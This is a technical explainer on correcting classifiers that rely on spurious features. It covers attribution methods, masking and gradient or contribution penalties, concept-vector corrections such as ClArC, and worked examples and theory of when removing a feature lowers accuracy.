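# Masking Spurious Features During Fine-Tuning: Evidence, Failures and the Loss of Useful Cues

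## Spurious features, attributions and the repeated audit

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they pick up whatever separates the classes in those examples, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Masking spurious features during fine-tuning is a way to repair a classifier that has learned such irrelevant features. An engineer inspects the trained classifier to see which parts of the input drive its outputs, and marks the parts that should not matter. The engineer then trains the classifier a little further (fine-tuning) with those parts hidden or penalised, and inspects it again.

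In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 21,804 photographs from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A coloured patch, which some researchers describe as a calibration chart and others as a band-aid, appears beside the lesion in 46% of the benign photographs and none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches from benign photographs into 361 malignant ones from the test set, taking care not to cover the lesion. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

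The patch is a spurious feature, or shortcut: an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so where the model is used. The colour and outline of the lesion are core features, which bear on the label by the definition of the task. The classifier came to rely on the patch through standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average error on the training data:

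(1/N) Σᵢ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i and yᵢ is its label. A correct answer contributes equally to the average whether it is based on the lesion or the patch, and the rule "patch, therefore benign" is correct for all 8,973 photographs that contain a patch.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a set of features relevant to the intended task and counts every correlation between the label and any other feature as spurious. Its running example is a classifier that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds and relies on the background. The water is spurious if the task is to name the bird from its appearance, but if the task were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's shape would be spurious.

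The survey also distinguishes between correlations that come from how a dataset was sampled and those that exist in the world. The ISIC patches look like the first kind, a result of how people assembled the archive, and the same correlation need not appear in any clinic. Water behind waterbirds is the second kind and will appear in most new photographs too, so a classifier that ignores it may well do worse on most of them and better on the exceptions. Much of the disagreement about whether masking works comes from which kind of correlation the experimenters chose.

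### How attribution methods score features

The audit requires an attribution, which is a score for how much each part of an input or each internal unit of the model contributed to the output. Four attribution methods recur in the studies.

Input gradients are the simplest attribution method. For each input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, the method computes the derivative of the model's output with respect to that value, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network scores every pixel. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built their correction method in *Right for the Right Reasons* on these scores, but they concede that the gradient can be close to zero far from the boundary between two classes, even for a feature that matters.

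LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the model as a black box. It divides the input into components, such as words or image regions, makes many copies with some components removed, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. Each component's weight is its attribution, and the sign shows whether the component pushed the output towards or away from the predicted class. On images of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for gradients. This difference matters if every round of the loop requires explanations for a whole training set.

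Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry heatmap that locates regions better than it locates single pixels.

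Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network from the output score. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed across the input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its use on a network that predicts which movement a person is imagining from brain recordings. The heatmaps showed which part of the brain the prediction "right hand" or "foot" came from.

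### The loop

People were using classifiers' explanations to correct them before anyone did this with deep networks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists EluciDebug, a 2010 system in which users re-weighted features by hand. Ross and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2017. They added a grey swatch to a corner of each digit image, with a shade that encoded the digit in the training data but not in the test data. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When they marked the swatches as irrelevant and penalised the network's gradients there, test accuracy rose to match that of a network trained on clean digits.

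A year later, Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, added a user to the process and called it explanatory interactive learning. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, described six such methods using the same four modules (select, explain, obtain, revise). Dividing the process into five steps makes it easier to see where errors enter.

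1. Audit. The engineer takes the trained classifier and a set of inputs, runs an attribution method, and gets a score for each part of each input.
2. Flag. A person, a rule or a second model takes the high-scoring features and decides which of them are irrelevant to the task. The output is a set of flagged features, usually in the form of a mask that marks their position in each input.
3. Suppress. The engineer takes the mask and the training data and produces either altered data, in which a neutral value replaces each flagged feature (masking), or an altered training objective that penalises reliance on it (down-weighting).
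4. Fine-tune. Further training takes the current classifier and the altered data or objective, and yields a new classifier.
5. Re-audit. The engineer runs the attribution method and a set of tests on the new classifier, then stops or goes back to the second step.

Only the second step calls for a judgement about the task, and researchers have made that judgement in very different ways. Teso and Kersting leave it to the user. Their system shows one example at a time with the model's prediction and a LIME explanation, and it asks the user to correct the explanation only when the prediction is right and the explanation is wrong. They define the correction as the set of components j that have a nonzero LIME weight (|wⱼ| > 0) and that the user believes to be irrelevant. The procedure does not check whether that belief is correct.

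Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used a rule instead of a user to find the ISIC patches. They divided each photograph into segments and flagged those whose colour differed strongly from a typical light skin tone. They acknowledge that the "right reasons" are whatever the practitioner supplies, and that wrong ones will produce a wrong model. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, split the work between people and software. The software groups similar heatmaps, or collects the images in which some internal concept of the network contributes most, and a person picks out the suspicious groups. The software then fits a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the network's internal activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and uses it to locate the artefact in the remaining images.

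Ross and colleagues also ran the loop with no judge at all, in a procedure that they call "find-another-explanation". They train a model without any mask, flag every input position whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one (often 0.67), and train a second model with a penalty on those positions. Then they add the second model's strongest positions to the mask and train a third:

A₀ = 0, A₁ = M_c[θ₀], A₂ = M_c[θ₁] ∪ A₁, and so on,

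where Aᵢ is the mask for round i and M_c[θ] marks the strongest positions of the model with parameters θ. They stop when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change.

In their toy dataset, two rules separated the classes equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left to use and did no better than guessing. The procedure removes valid rules as readily as accidental patterns in the data. Ross and colleagues therefore offer the models as a range for an expert to choose from, and do not treat the last one as the corrected model.

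Other stopping rules are looser. Teso and Kersting stop when the query budget runs out or the model is "good enough". Pahde and colleagues stop when the audit finds no further weakness. They keep the penalties from earlier rounds in force during later ones, so that the network does not relearn an artefact it has already stopped using.

### Two errors and four measures

The loop can fail because the classifier still relies on the shortcut after fine-tuning. It can also cause signal loss, a fall in performance that occurs because suppression also removed information useful for the task. This could happen if a mask overlaps the edge of a lesion, or if a judge wrongly calls a core feature irrelevant.

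Worst-group accuracy is the usual test for the first error. The tester divides the test data into groups by label and shortcut value, computes accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. A classifier that relies on the patch should do badly on benign lesions without one. Signal loss can also lower worst-group accuracy, but the scores for the individual groups help to show which error occurred. In the ISIC experiment of *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), two penalty methods raised accuracy on patch-free benign images but lowered it on cancerous ones. That experiment has only three groups because the archive contains no malignant lesions with a patch, the group in which the shortcut would do the most harm.

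A poisoned test set fills the gap. The tester inserts the artefact into test images, as Nauta and colleagues did, and compares accuracy with and without it. A large difference suggests that the classifier still responds to the artefact. But Pahde and colleagues point out that an inserted artefact may cover clinically useful parts of the image, and Nauta and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained without patches may be less accurate on images with them simply because they are unfamiliar.

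Attribution on the artefact is the share of the total attribution score that falls inside the mask. It is quick to compute, but because many methods train the network to lower it, it can fall even when the network still relies on the artefact. When Friedrich and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on the digits with swatches, attention to the swatch fell from 23.1% to 0.0% as measured by gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% as measured by LIME on the same networks. The measure can also miss an improvement. One method that Pahde and colleagues tried improved scores on poisoned images but hardly changed the attribution.

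The remaining measure is accuracy on the original test set, which most readers look for first. It cannot reveal signal loss by itself, because the original test set usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, and using the shortcut raises the uncorrected classifier's score. Nauta and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this gain. Their classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly clears, was 0.750 on the full test set. On benign photographs with a patch it was 0.999, and it dropped to 0.788 when the researchers filled in the patches with artificial skin. The patch therefore raised specificity by about 21 percentage points on the 46% of benign photographs that had one, which adds roughly 10 points to the overall specificity.

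The network could lose those 10 points after a perfect correction, but it could also lose 10 points after a failed one that left the patch alone and blurred the lesion. Fine-tuning may also improve the network's use of core features, which raises the score. The change in original accuracy is therefore the accuracy gained from core features, minus the accuracy lost from core features, minus the accuracy lost from the shortcut, and the total alone isn't enough to work out these three amounts.

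In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied diseased sugar beet leaves. Their network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) partly by using the agar gel under the leaf samples. After they penalised attention to the gel, it scored 95% on the original test. When they replaced the background of the test images with the average colour values of the full training images, the uncorrected network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one 82%. The size of the gain depends on the replacement. With average values from the background alone, the scores were 81% and 87%.

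The same problem affects the tuning of the loop. Engineers normally choose settings, such as penalty strength, by accuracy on held-out validation data. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the validation data share the misleading feature, because accuracy will then tend to favour settings that keep the model relying on it.

### The loop among other remedies

Steinmann and colleagues sort remedies by whether they act on the dataset, on the model during training, or when the model is used. Masking acts on the dataset, while down-weighting acts during training. The main alternatives during training work with groups of examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error, and sample reweighting gives rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, more influence. In their basic form, these methods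 require group labels and examples in which the shortcut fails, but they don't require anyone to mark where the shortcut is in the image.

The loop has roughly the opposite requirements. It doesn't need counterexamples, but a person or a method must identify the feature. According to the survey, if a decoy appears in every training image, Group DRO can never recover the model, while the case is particularly easy for explanatory interactive learning. A patch or a photographer's tag can be marked on the image, but image quality, which some medical classifiers have relied on, has no location to mark. Pahde and colleagues leave artefacts of that kind to future work.

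The survey's main criticism of evaluation applies to all these remedies. Researchers typically test on data without the known shortcut. A good score there shows that the model no longer depends on that feature, but not which features it uses instead. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which removing one shortcut led models to exploit another.

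## How flagged features are suppressed during training

Engineers can suppress a flagged feature by hiding it in the input, penalising the classifier for using it, or altering the network's internal activations. These methods need different kinds of annotation.

| Method | When it acts | Annotation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input mask | Fine-tuning, and at test time if the feature can be located in new inputs | Position of the feature in every affected input |
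| Gradient penalty (RRR) | Fine-tuning only | Position of the feature in at least some inputs |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | Fine-tuning only | Position of the feature, from a person or a rule |
| Augmentive ClArC | Fine-tuning only | A yes-or-no label for the artefact on example inputs |
| Projective ClArC | Test time only, with no fine-tuning | The same yes-or-no label |

### An example with two cues

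Suppose a label Y and two cues each take the value +1 or −1, and both labels are equally common. The core cue C agrees with the label in 80% of examples and the spurious cue S in 90%. The two cues are independent given the label. The classifier predicts the sign of aC + bS, where the least-squares weights a and b minimise the average of (Y − aC − bS)².

The product of C and Y averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For S and Y the average is 0.8, and for the two cues together it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The best weights therefore satisfy

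a + 0.48b = 0.6
0.48a + b = 0.8

which gives a ≈ 0.28 and b ≈ 0.67. Whenever the cues disagree, S outweighs C. The classifier simply follows S, which makes it right 90% of the time overall and wrong on every example where S contradicts the label.

Adding a penalty of b² to the objective changes the second equation to 0.48a + 2b = 0.8, and the weights become 0.46 for C and 0.29 for S. The model then follows C whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy is 80% whether or not S is misleading. Removing S completely changes the weights to 0.60 and 0 but leads to the same decisions.

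The weights change gradually as the penalty gets stronger, but the classifier's decisions flip all at once, at a strength of about 0.49. At a strength of 0.4, the weight b has already fallen from 0.67 to 0.44, which would look like progress in an audit, but every prediction is still the same as before.

### Masking the input

An input mask m has the value 0 at flagged positions and 1 everywhere else. The engineer replaces each input x by

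x′ = x ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. This sets the flagged positions to zero. To use some other fill value r, such as the average colour, the engineer adds r ⊙ (1 − m).

A classifier fine-tuned with a mask can still rely on the masked feature once the mask is removed. Suppose the engineer sets S to 0 in every training example and fine-tunes the original classifier from its weights of a = 0.28 and b = 0.67. The error no longer depends on b, so training raises a to 0.60 and leaves b at 0.67. On new inputs without a mask, the classifier still follows S. The weight of 0 in the example above is correct only if the mask stays on at test time or something else, such as a general penalty on large weights, shrinks b. The effect is less clear-cut in image networks, which apply the same filters at every position, but the masked training data still contain no examples of how to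 treat the artefact.

If the engineer replaces S with random values unrelated to the label, any weight on S adds error, so training pushes b to zero. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant called explanatory interactive learning, which adds copies of the affected examples with the artefact replaced by noise or another pattern. The originals stay in the training data, so the artefact keeps some predictive value. In the two-cue example, adding one randomised copy per original gives weights of 0.53 and 0.27.

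### Penalising the gradient

The "Right for the Right Reasons" (RRR) loss leaves the input alone. Ross and colleagues record the flagged positions in a matrix A, where A_nd is 1 if position d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. They then minimise

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to that class. The first term is the ordinary classification error and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The middle term takes the derivative of the log probabilities with respect to each input value, keeps only the flagged positions, and adds up the squares. In the two-cue classifier the derivative of the output with respect to S is simply b, so the penalty on b² was a gradient penalty too.

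Ross and colleagues chose to penalise features rather than remove them because even masks drawn by people may be imprecise, and the model can still use a penalised feature if doing so reduces classification error enough. They also penalise gradients on irrelevant features rather than rewarding gradients on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

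Examples without annotation have a row of zeros in A, so they add nothing to the penalty. On a toy dataset of small coloured images, the researchers needed annotations for about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from one rule to another. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 annotations were enough. They recommend setting the strength λ₁ so that the classification error and the gradient penalty have similar magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but at far larger values the penalty outweighed the classification error so heavily that the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

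Pahde and colleagues found the gradients of deep networks too variable for this squared penalty and replaced it with a cosine similarity:

R = (|∇ₓ f_p| · M) / (‖∇ₓ f_p‖ ‖M‖)

Here f_p is the network's score for the class it predicts, before conversion to a probability, M is the mask with 1 at flagged positions, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The cosine is 0 if none of the gradient falls inside the mask, and it depends on where the gradient lies but not on its size. For the uncorrected two-cue classifier it is 0.92. Halving both weights would divide the squared penalty by four but leave the cosine and every decision unchanged. A network can therefore lower the squared penalty by shrinking all its gradients, which does not lower the cosine.

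Anders and colleagues conclude that a penalty on explanations can't guarantee a change in which features the model uses, a weakness both versions share. They point to work in which researchers manipulated networks to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions. In Friedrich and colleagues' digit experiment, the swatch vanished from the gradients but not from the LIME explanations, which suggests that an explanation can stop showing a feature the model still uses, even when no one intends it.

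### Penalising contribution scores

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which Rieger and colleagues introduced, uses a different attribution. Contextual decomposition takes a group of input features and divides the network's output score into two parts, β and γ. It applies the split layer by layer on the way from input to output. β is the contribution of the chosen group and γ is everything else, and the two always add up to the original score. The training objective is

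L = classification error + λ Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − e_i,S|

where S ranges over the groups that someone has annotated in example i, and e_i,S is the importance that the group should have. For a patch beside a skin lesion, the target is zero.

A gradient penalty is based on how the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly, while the contribution score β measures how much a whole region contributed to the output, including through interactions among its pixels. An engineer can also use β to penalise the contributions of individual pixels without penalising their interactions. Rieger and colleagues did this with coloured digits, because a single pixel shows colour but not shape.

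CDEP also needs less memory than a gradient penalty. Minimising a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, and according to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest version more than doubles the memory needed for training. Contextual decomposition, which CDEP uses instead, adds only a small constant amount. With CDEP, an engineer can also freeze the early layers and fine-tune the last few without computing gradients for the frozen ones. A rule, such as a list of gendered words, can mark the features to suppress.

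### Changing activations along a concept direction

In Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, the engineer fits a concept activation vector v to the activations of one layer of the network. The vector points from inputs without the artefact to inputs with it. Fitting v requires only a yes-or-no label for whether each input contains the artefact, so ClArC can handle artefacts that have no location. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) applies ClArC to a change in the brightness of chest X-rays.

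Both versions of ClArC shift the activations a(x) along this direction:

a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)v

Augmentive ClArC chooses γ(x) during fine-tuning so that every example, whatever its class, reaches the average level of examples with the artefact. The artefact signal then no longer separates the classes, and the later layers have to find something else that does. Projective ClArC does the reverse at test time, bringing every example to the average level of examples without the artefact. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write this second version as

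a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the artefact-free examples. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an example lies from that average in the artefact's direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. For several artefacts at once, the vectors become the columns of a matrix V, and v vᵀ becomes V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If every other concept lies at right angles to v, the formula removes only the artefact. Correlated data make such a direction hard to find. In the two-cue example, C averages 0.48 when S is +1 and −0.48 when S is −1. Fitting v as the difference between the average (C, S) in the two groups therefore gives (0.96, 2). This direction points partly along the core cue, so projecting it out would also remove some of that cue.

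To test how accurately concept vectors capture an artefact's effect, Bareeva and colleagues inserted the artefact into images and recorded how the activations of an 18-layer network changed. They compared that change with several concept vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. One method computes the vectors by modelling how activations change with the artefact. Its vectors scored 0.56 for a green box in synthetic bird pictures and 0.47 for a light reflection in skin photographs when fitted to the ordinary training images. The scores were 0.82 and 0.62 for vectors fitted to pairs of images that differed only in the artefact. Researchers originally used the weights of a linear classifier as concept vectors, and these never scored above 0.35.

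Suppressing an artefact can cause errors even when its direction is perfect, because the absence of an artefact can also be evidence. If S = −1 means "no artefact", projective ClArC turns every example into one with S = −1. The uncorrected two-cue classifier then computes 0.28C − 0.67, which is always negative, so it predicts −1 for every example. Similarly, the skin photographs without a patch are more likely to be malignant, so a classifier that treats every photograph as patch-free could classify too many as malignant.

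To avoid weakening useful features, Bareeva and colleagues apply the projection only under set conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class or a detector finds the artefact. In their example, a network recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdle direction also weakens the stripe feature, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Applying the projection only when the network predicts "horse" leaves zebra predictions unchanged.

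### Hard and soft masks

A hard mask either removes a feature or keeps it. A soft mask gives each position a weight between 0 and 1, or is applied with some probability. The 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues derives both kinds from the same heatmap of an artefact, which serves as a soft mask directly or as a hard mask once cut off at a threshold. These masks can miss part of the artefact. In skin images with a black microscope circle, the heatmaps covered mostly the circle's edge, because the networks relied on that area, so the masks would leave the rest of the circle unsuppressed.

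Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use probabilities. Their method, divergence-based regularization, is for language classifiers such as BERT, and it flags tokens (words or pieces of words) without asking a person. It scores each token by integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. The N highest-scoring tokens count as shortcuts. The hard version replaces all of them with a mask token and trains the model with

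L = classification error + λ · JSD(p_masked, p_original)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for the masked and the original text. The classification error still comes from the original text, so the model never has to work from masked text alone, and nobody has to mask anything at test time.

Li and colleagues see two problems with the hard version. The top tokens may be genuine evidence, and deleting them can destroy the meaning of the sentence. If a review calls a film "excellent", the word has a high attribution because it deserves one. Their soft version therefore estimates a "shortcut degree" for each example:

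1. A second model sees only the flagged tokens and predicts the label, giving probabilities p₁ to p_K for the K possible labels.
2. The variance of these probabilities, s² = Σ_j (p_j − p̄)² / (K − 1), measures how confident the prediction is, where p̄ is their average.
3. Rescaling within the training batch, ŝ² = (s² − min) / (max − min), gives a number between 0 and 1.
4. The method masks the flagged tokens with probability ŝ², drawing afresh in each pass through the data.

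With three labels, for instance, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.24, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have a variance of 0.023. If variances in the batch range from 0 to 0.24, the method always applies masking in the first example and applies it about one time in ten in the second.

The soft version scored higher than the hard one on all eight test sets. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which models do badly if they rely on shared words, standard BERT scored 62.4%, the hard version 67.4% and the soft version 68.6%. The largest difference was on a set of altered fact-checking claims, where the soft version scored 59.2% and both the hard version and standard BERT scored 55.1%. That set has only 712 examples, so the gap is about 29 examples. On the other seven sets, the soft version was 0.4 to 1.5 points ahead of the hard one.

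This supports masking less often, but it doesn't show that the shortcut degree distinguishes shortcuts from signal. A model given only the word "excellent" will also predict a positive review with confidence, so the example gets a high shortcut degree and the method usually masks the word. The rescaling makes this worse by giving the most confident example in every batch a probability of 1, even if the batch contains no shortcut.

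### How the mask itself can mislead

A convolutional network can't skip a region of an image, so every mask needs a fill value, which the network processes as part of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of blacking out square patches of photographs on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the content.

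The same bias affects the audit, since LIME also works by removing parts of the input. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with each other little more than random ones did. A poor choice of fill can therefore lead auditors to flag the wrong features before suppression begins.

One remedy is to use a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate patches. The engineer can leave out the masked patches instead of filling them in, and Jain and colleagues found that the predictions then stayed close to the original ones. The other remedy is to train the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, it became much less sensitive to the black squares.

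Fine-tuning on masked images gets the network used to the masks, but the network can also start to learn from them. In the skin archive, only benign photographs have patches, so only benign photographs receive a mask. If the engineer paints each patch grey, the rule "grey rectangle, therefore benign" is correct for the same 8,973 photographs as the old rule about patches. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this effect as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

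Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out when this happens. Their setting is a test of attribution methods in which the tester removes the highest-scoring pixels, retrains the network and sees how far accuracy falls. They use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label C, a mask M and a masked image x′,

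I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the masked image contains about the label. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, the second is the information in the mask, and the last is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the masked image. If the fill is easy to recognise, the masked image already contains the whole mask, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask.

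On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. These masks marked the most influential pixels of each image, so they may have traced the object. A mask over a skin patch would not trace the object, but its presence alone reveals the label.

The shape of a mask can reveal the label, so one solution is to fill the masked area in a way that is hard to spot. Each missing pixel is replaced with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little random noise. This may not be enough. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that test scores based on this fill still changed when smoothing the attribution maps altered the shape of the masks. An engineer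 could also place masks of the same shape in training photographs of both classes, so that a mask no longer predicts the label. Gradient and CDEP penalties avoid the problem because they leave the training images unchanged.

### Keeping earlier masks and deciding when to stop

A suppressed shortcut still predicts the label in the original training data, so if the engineer removes its penalty after one round to work on another feature, the model relearns the shortcut because using it reduces classification error.

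In the two-cue example, if a rule masks the strongest cue in each round and removes the previous mask, training alternates between two classifiers without end. Round one masks S, and C gets a weight of 0.60. Round two masks C and unmasks S, which gets a weight of 0.80. Round three masks S again, and the cycle repeats. If each mask is instead added to the earlier ones, as in Ross and colleagues' procedure, no cues are left after two rounds.

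Mistakes also accumulate across rounds. If a judge wrongly flags a core feature in the first round, that feature stays suppressed in every later one unless someone removes it from the mask. Each extra penalty also adds to the objective, so a penalty strength that balanced the classification error in round one may be too high by round four. Retained penalties don't always keep a feature suppressed, since some of Ross and colleagues' later digit models went back to using the swatches.

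The stopping rule determines the number of rounds, and each rule depends on an assumption that may be false. Stopping when accuracy drops assumes that the validation data do not contain the shortcut. In the two-cue example, successful suppression lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on data like the training set, so an engineer following this rule would discard the corrected classifier. On validation data where S is random, accuracy would rise from 50% to 80%.

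Stopping when the explanations no longer change assumes that the penalty is strong enough to change them. Ross and colleagues had to raise λ₁ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in the last round on their toy dataset, so unchanged explanations may only mean that the penalty is too weak. A fixed query budget only limits the number of queries, whether or not shortcuts remain.

Stopping when the audit finds nothing more is safe only if the audit can find every shortcut that matters. Pahde and colleagues inspected the internal concepts of networks that estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, and found that the networks relied on the lead letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand as a marker. All hands are scaled to a similar size, so the marker looks larger next to a small child's hand. Their other audit method, which groups similar heatmaps, produced no cluster for the marker, so a loop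 that used only that method would have stopped with the shortcut still in place.

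## Theory: when removing a feature makes a model worse

Even if the audit finds the right feature and the mask hides nothing else, the corrected classifier can be less accurate than the original. The training set may be too small to show how the core features relate to the label, which more data would fix. The flagged feature may also have contained information that no other feature has, in which case more data does not help.

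### What a model assumes about features it never saw vary

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) analysed the small-data problem in a setting that ought to favour removal. Each input has a vector z of d core features. The target is y = θ*ᵀz, where θ* holds the true weights. The spurious feature is another weighted sum of the same core features, s = β*ᵀz. There is no noise, so s adds no information about y beyond what z contains, and deleting s leaves z intact.

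There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the training set perfectly. The researchers use the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution, because earlier work found that gradient descent tends to reach it. They compare a core model, which uses only z, with a full model, which also uses s, with weight w.

Their smallest example has two core features with true weights θ* = [2, 2], and a spurious feature with β* = [1, a]. The only training example is z = [1, 0], for which s = 1 and y = 2. The second core feature is zero, so this training example contains no information about that feature's weight.

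The core model needs a weight of 2 on the first feature to fit the example. It leaves the second weight at 0, because any other value would increase the sum of squares, and so it learns [2, 0]. The full model only needs θ₁ + w = 2. The cheapest way to get there is θ₁ = 1 and w = 1, with a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4. On a new input it predicts z₁ + s. Since s = z₁ + a·z₂, that prediction equals

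2z₁ + a·z₂

The full model gives the second feature an implicit weight of a, although that feature never varied in the training data. The true weight is 2, so the core model is off by 2 and the full model by |a − 2|. Removing s therefore raises the error exactly when |a − 2| < 2, or 0 < a < 4. For the input z = [1, 1], the right answer is 4 and the core model predicts 2. The full model predicts 5 if a = 3, which is closer, and 1 if a = −1, which is further away.

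Neither model has learned anything about the second feature, so its weight in each is an assumption. Deleting the spurious feature changes that weight from *a* in the full model to zero in the core model, and zero is not a safer assumption than *a*.

### The general condition

To state when removal hurts in general, Khani and Liang separate the directions that the training inputs cover from those they don't. Let Π be the matrix that projects a vector onto the covered directions, so that I − Π, where I is the identity matrix, keeps only the uncovered part. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the test inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The full model's weight on s is

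ŵ = β*ᵀΠθ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

According to their Proposition 1, the full model has the lower error if and only if both of these conditions hold:

sign(β*ᵀΠθ*) = sign(β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ*)

|ŵ| < |2β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ* / β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*|

The spurious feature s and the target must be related in the same direction both in what the training data covered and in what they left out. The model must also not rely on s too heavily, given how strong the relation is in the part left out. In the small example, ŵ is 1 and the right-hand side is 4/|a|, so the conditions become a > 0 and |a| < 4, the range already found.

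Because Σ can differ between groups, the same deletion can help some people and harm others. Khani and Liang show this by adding a third core feature, with θ* = [2, 2, 2], β* = [1, 2, −2] and the single training example [1, 0, 0]. The full model's implicit weights are [2, 2, −2] and the core model's are [2, 0, 0]. Deletion hurts a group whose members differ mainly in the second feature, because the full model's weight on that feature is exactly right. It helps a group that differs mainly in the third, where the full model's weight is off by 4 and the core model's by only 2. If the two features vary independently, deletion lowers the average error whenever the third has more than a third of the variance of the second.

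### Why a balanced dataset gives no guarantee

Engineers often try to avoid shortcuts by balancing the data until the feature and the label are statistically independent. Both conditions in Proposition 1 depend on the core features in the training and test inputs, and a count of how often s occurs with y does not include those features.

In another of Khani and Liang's examples, θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training inputs are [1, 0, 0, 0], with y = 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with y = 0. Since s is 1 for both, it can't distinguish them. The full model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this lets it fit the data with smaller weights overall.

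| Test input | s | y | Core model predicts | Full model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [−1, −1, 1, −4] | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The top two rows are Khani and Liang's test inputs, and the core model does better on them. The bottom two rows have the same values of s and y, but the full model is exactly right on them and the core model is off by 1 each time. Someone who saw only s and y could not tell which test set they had.

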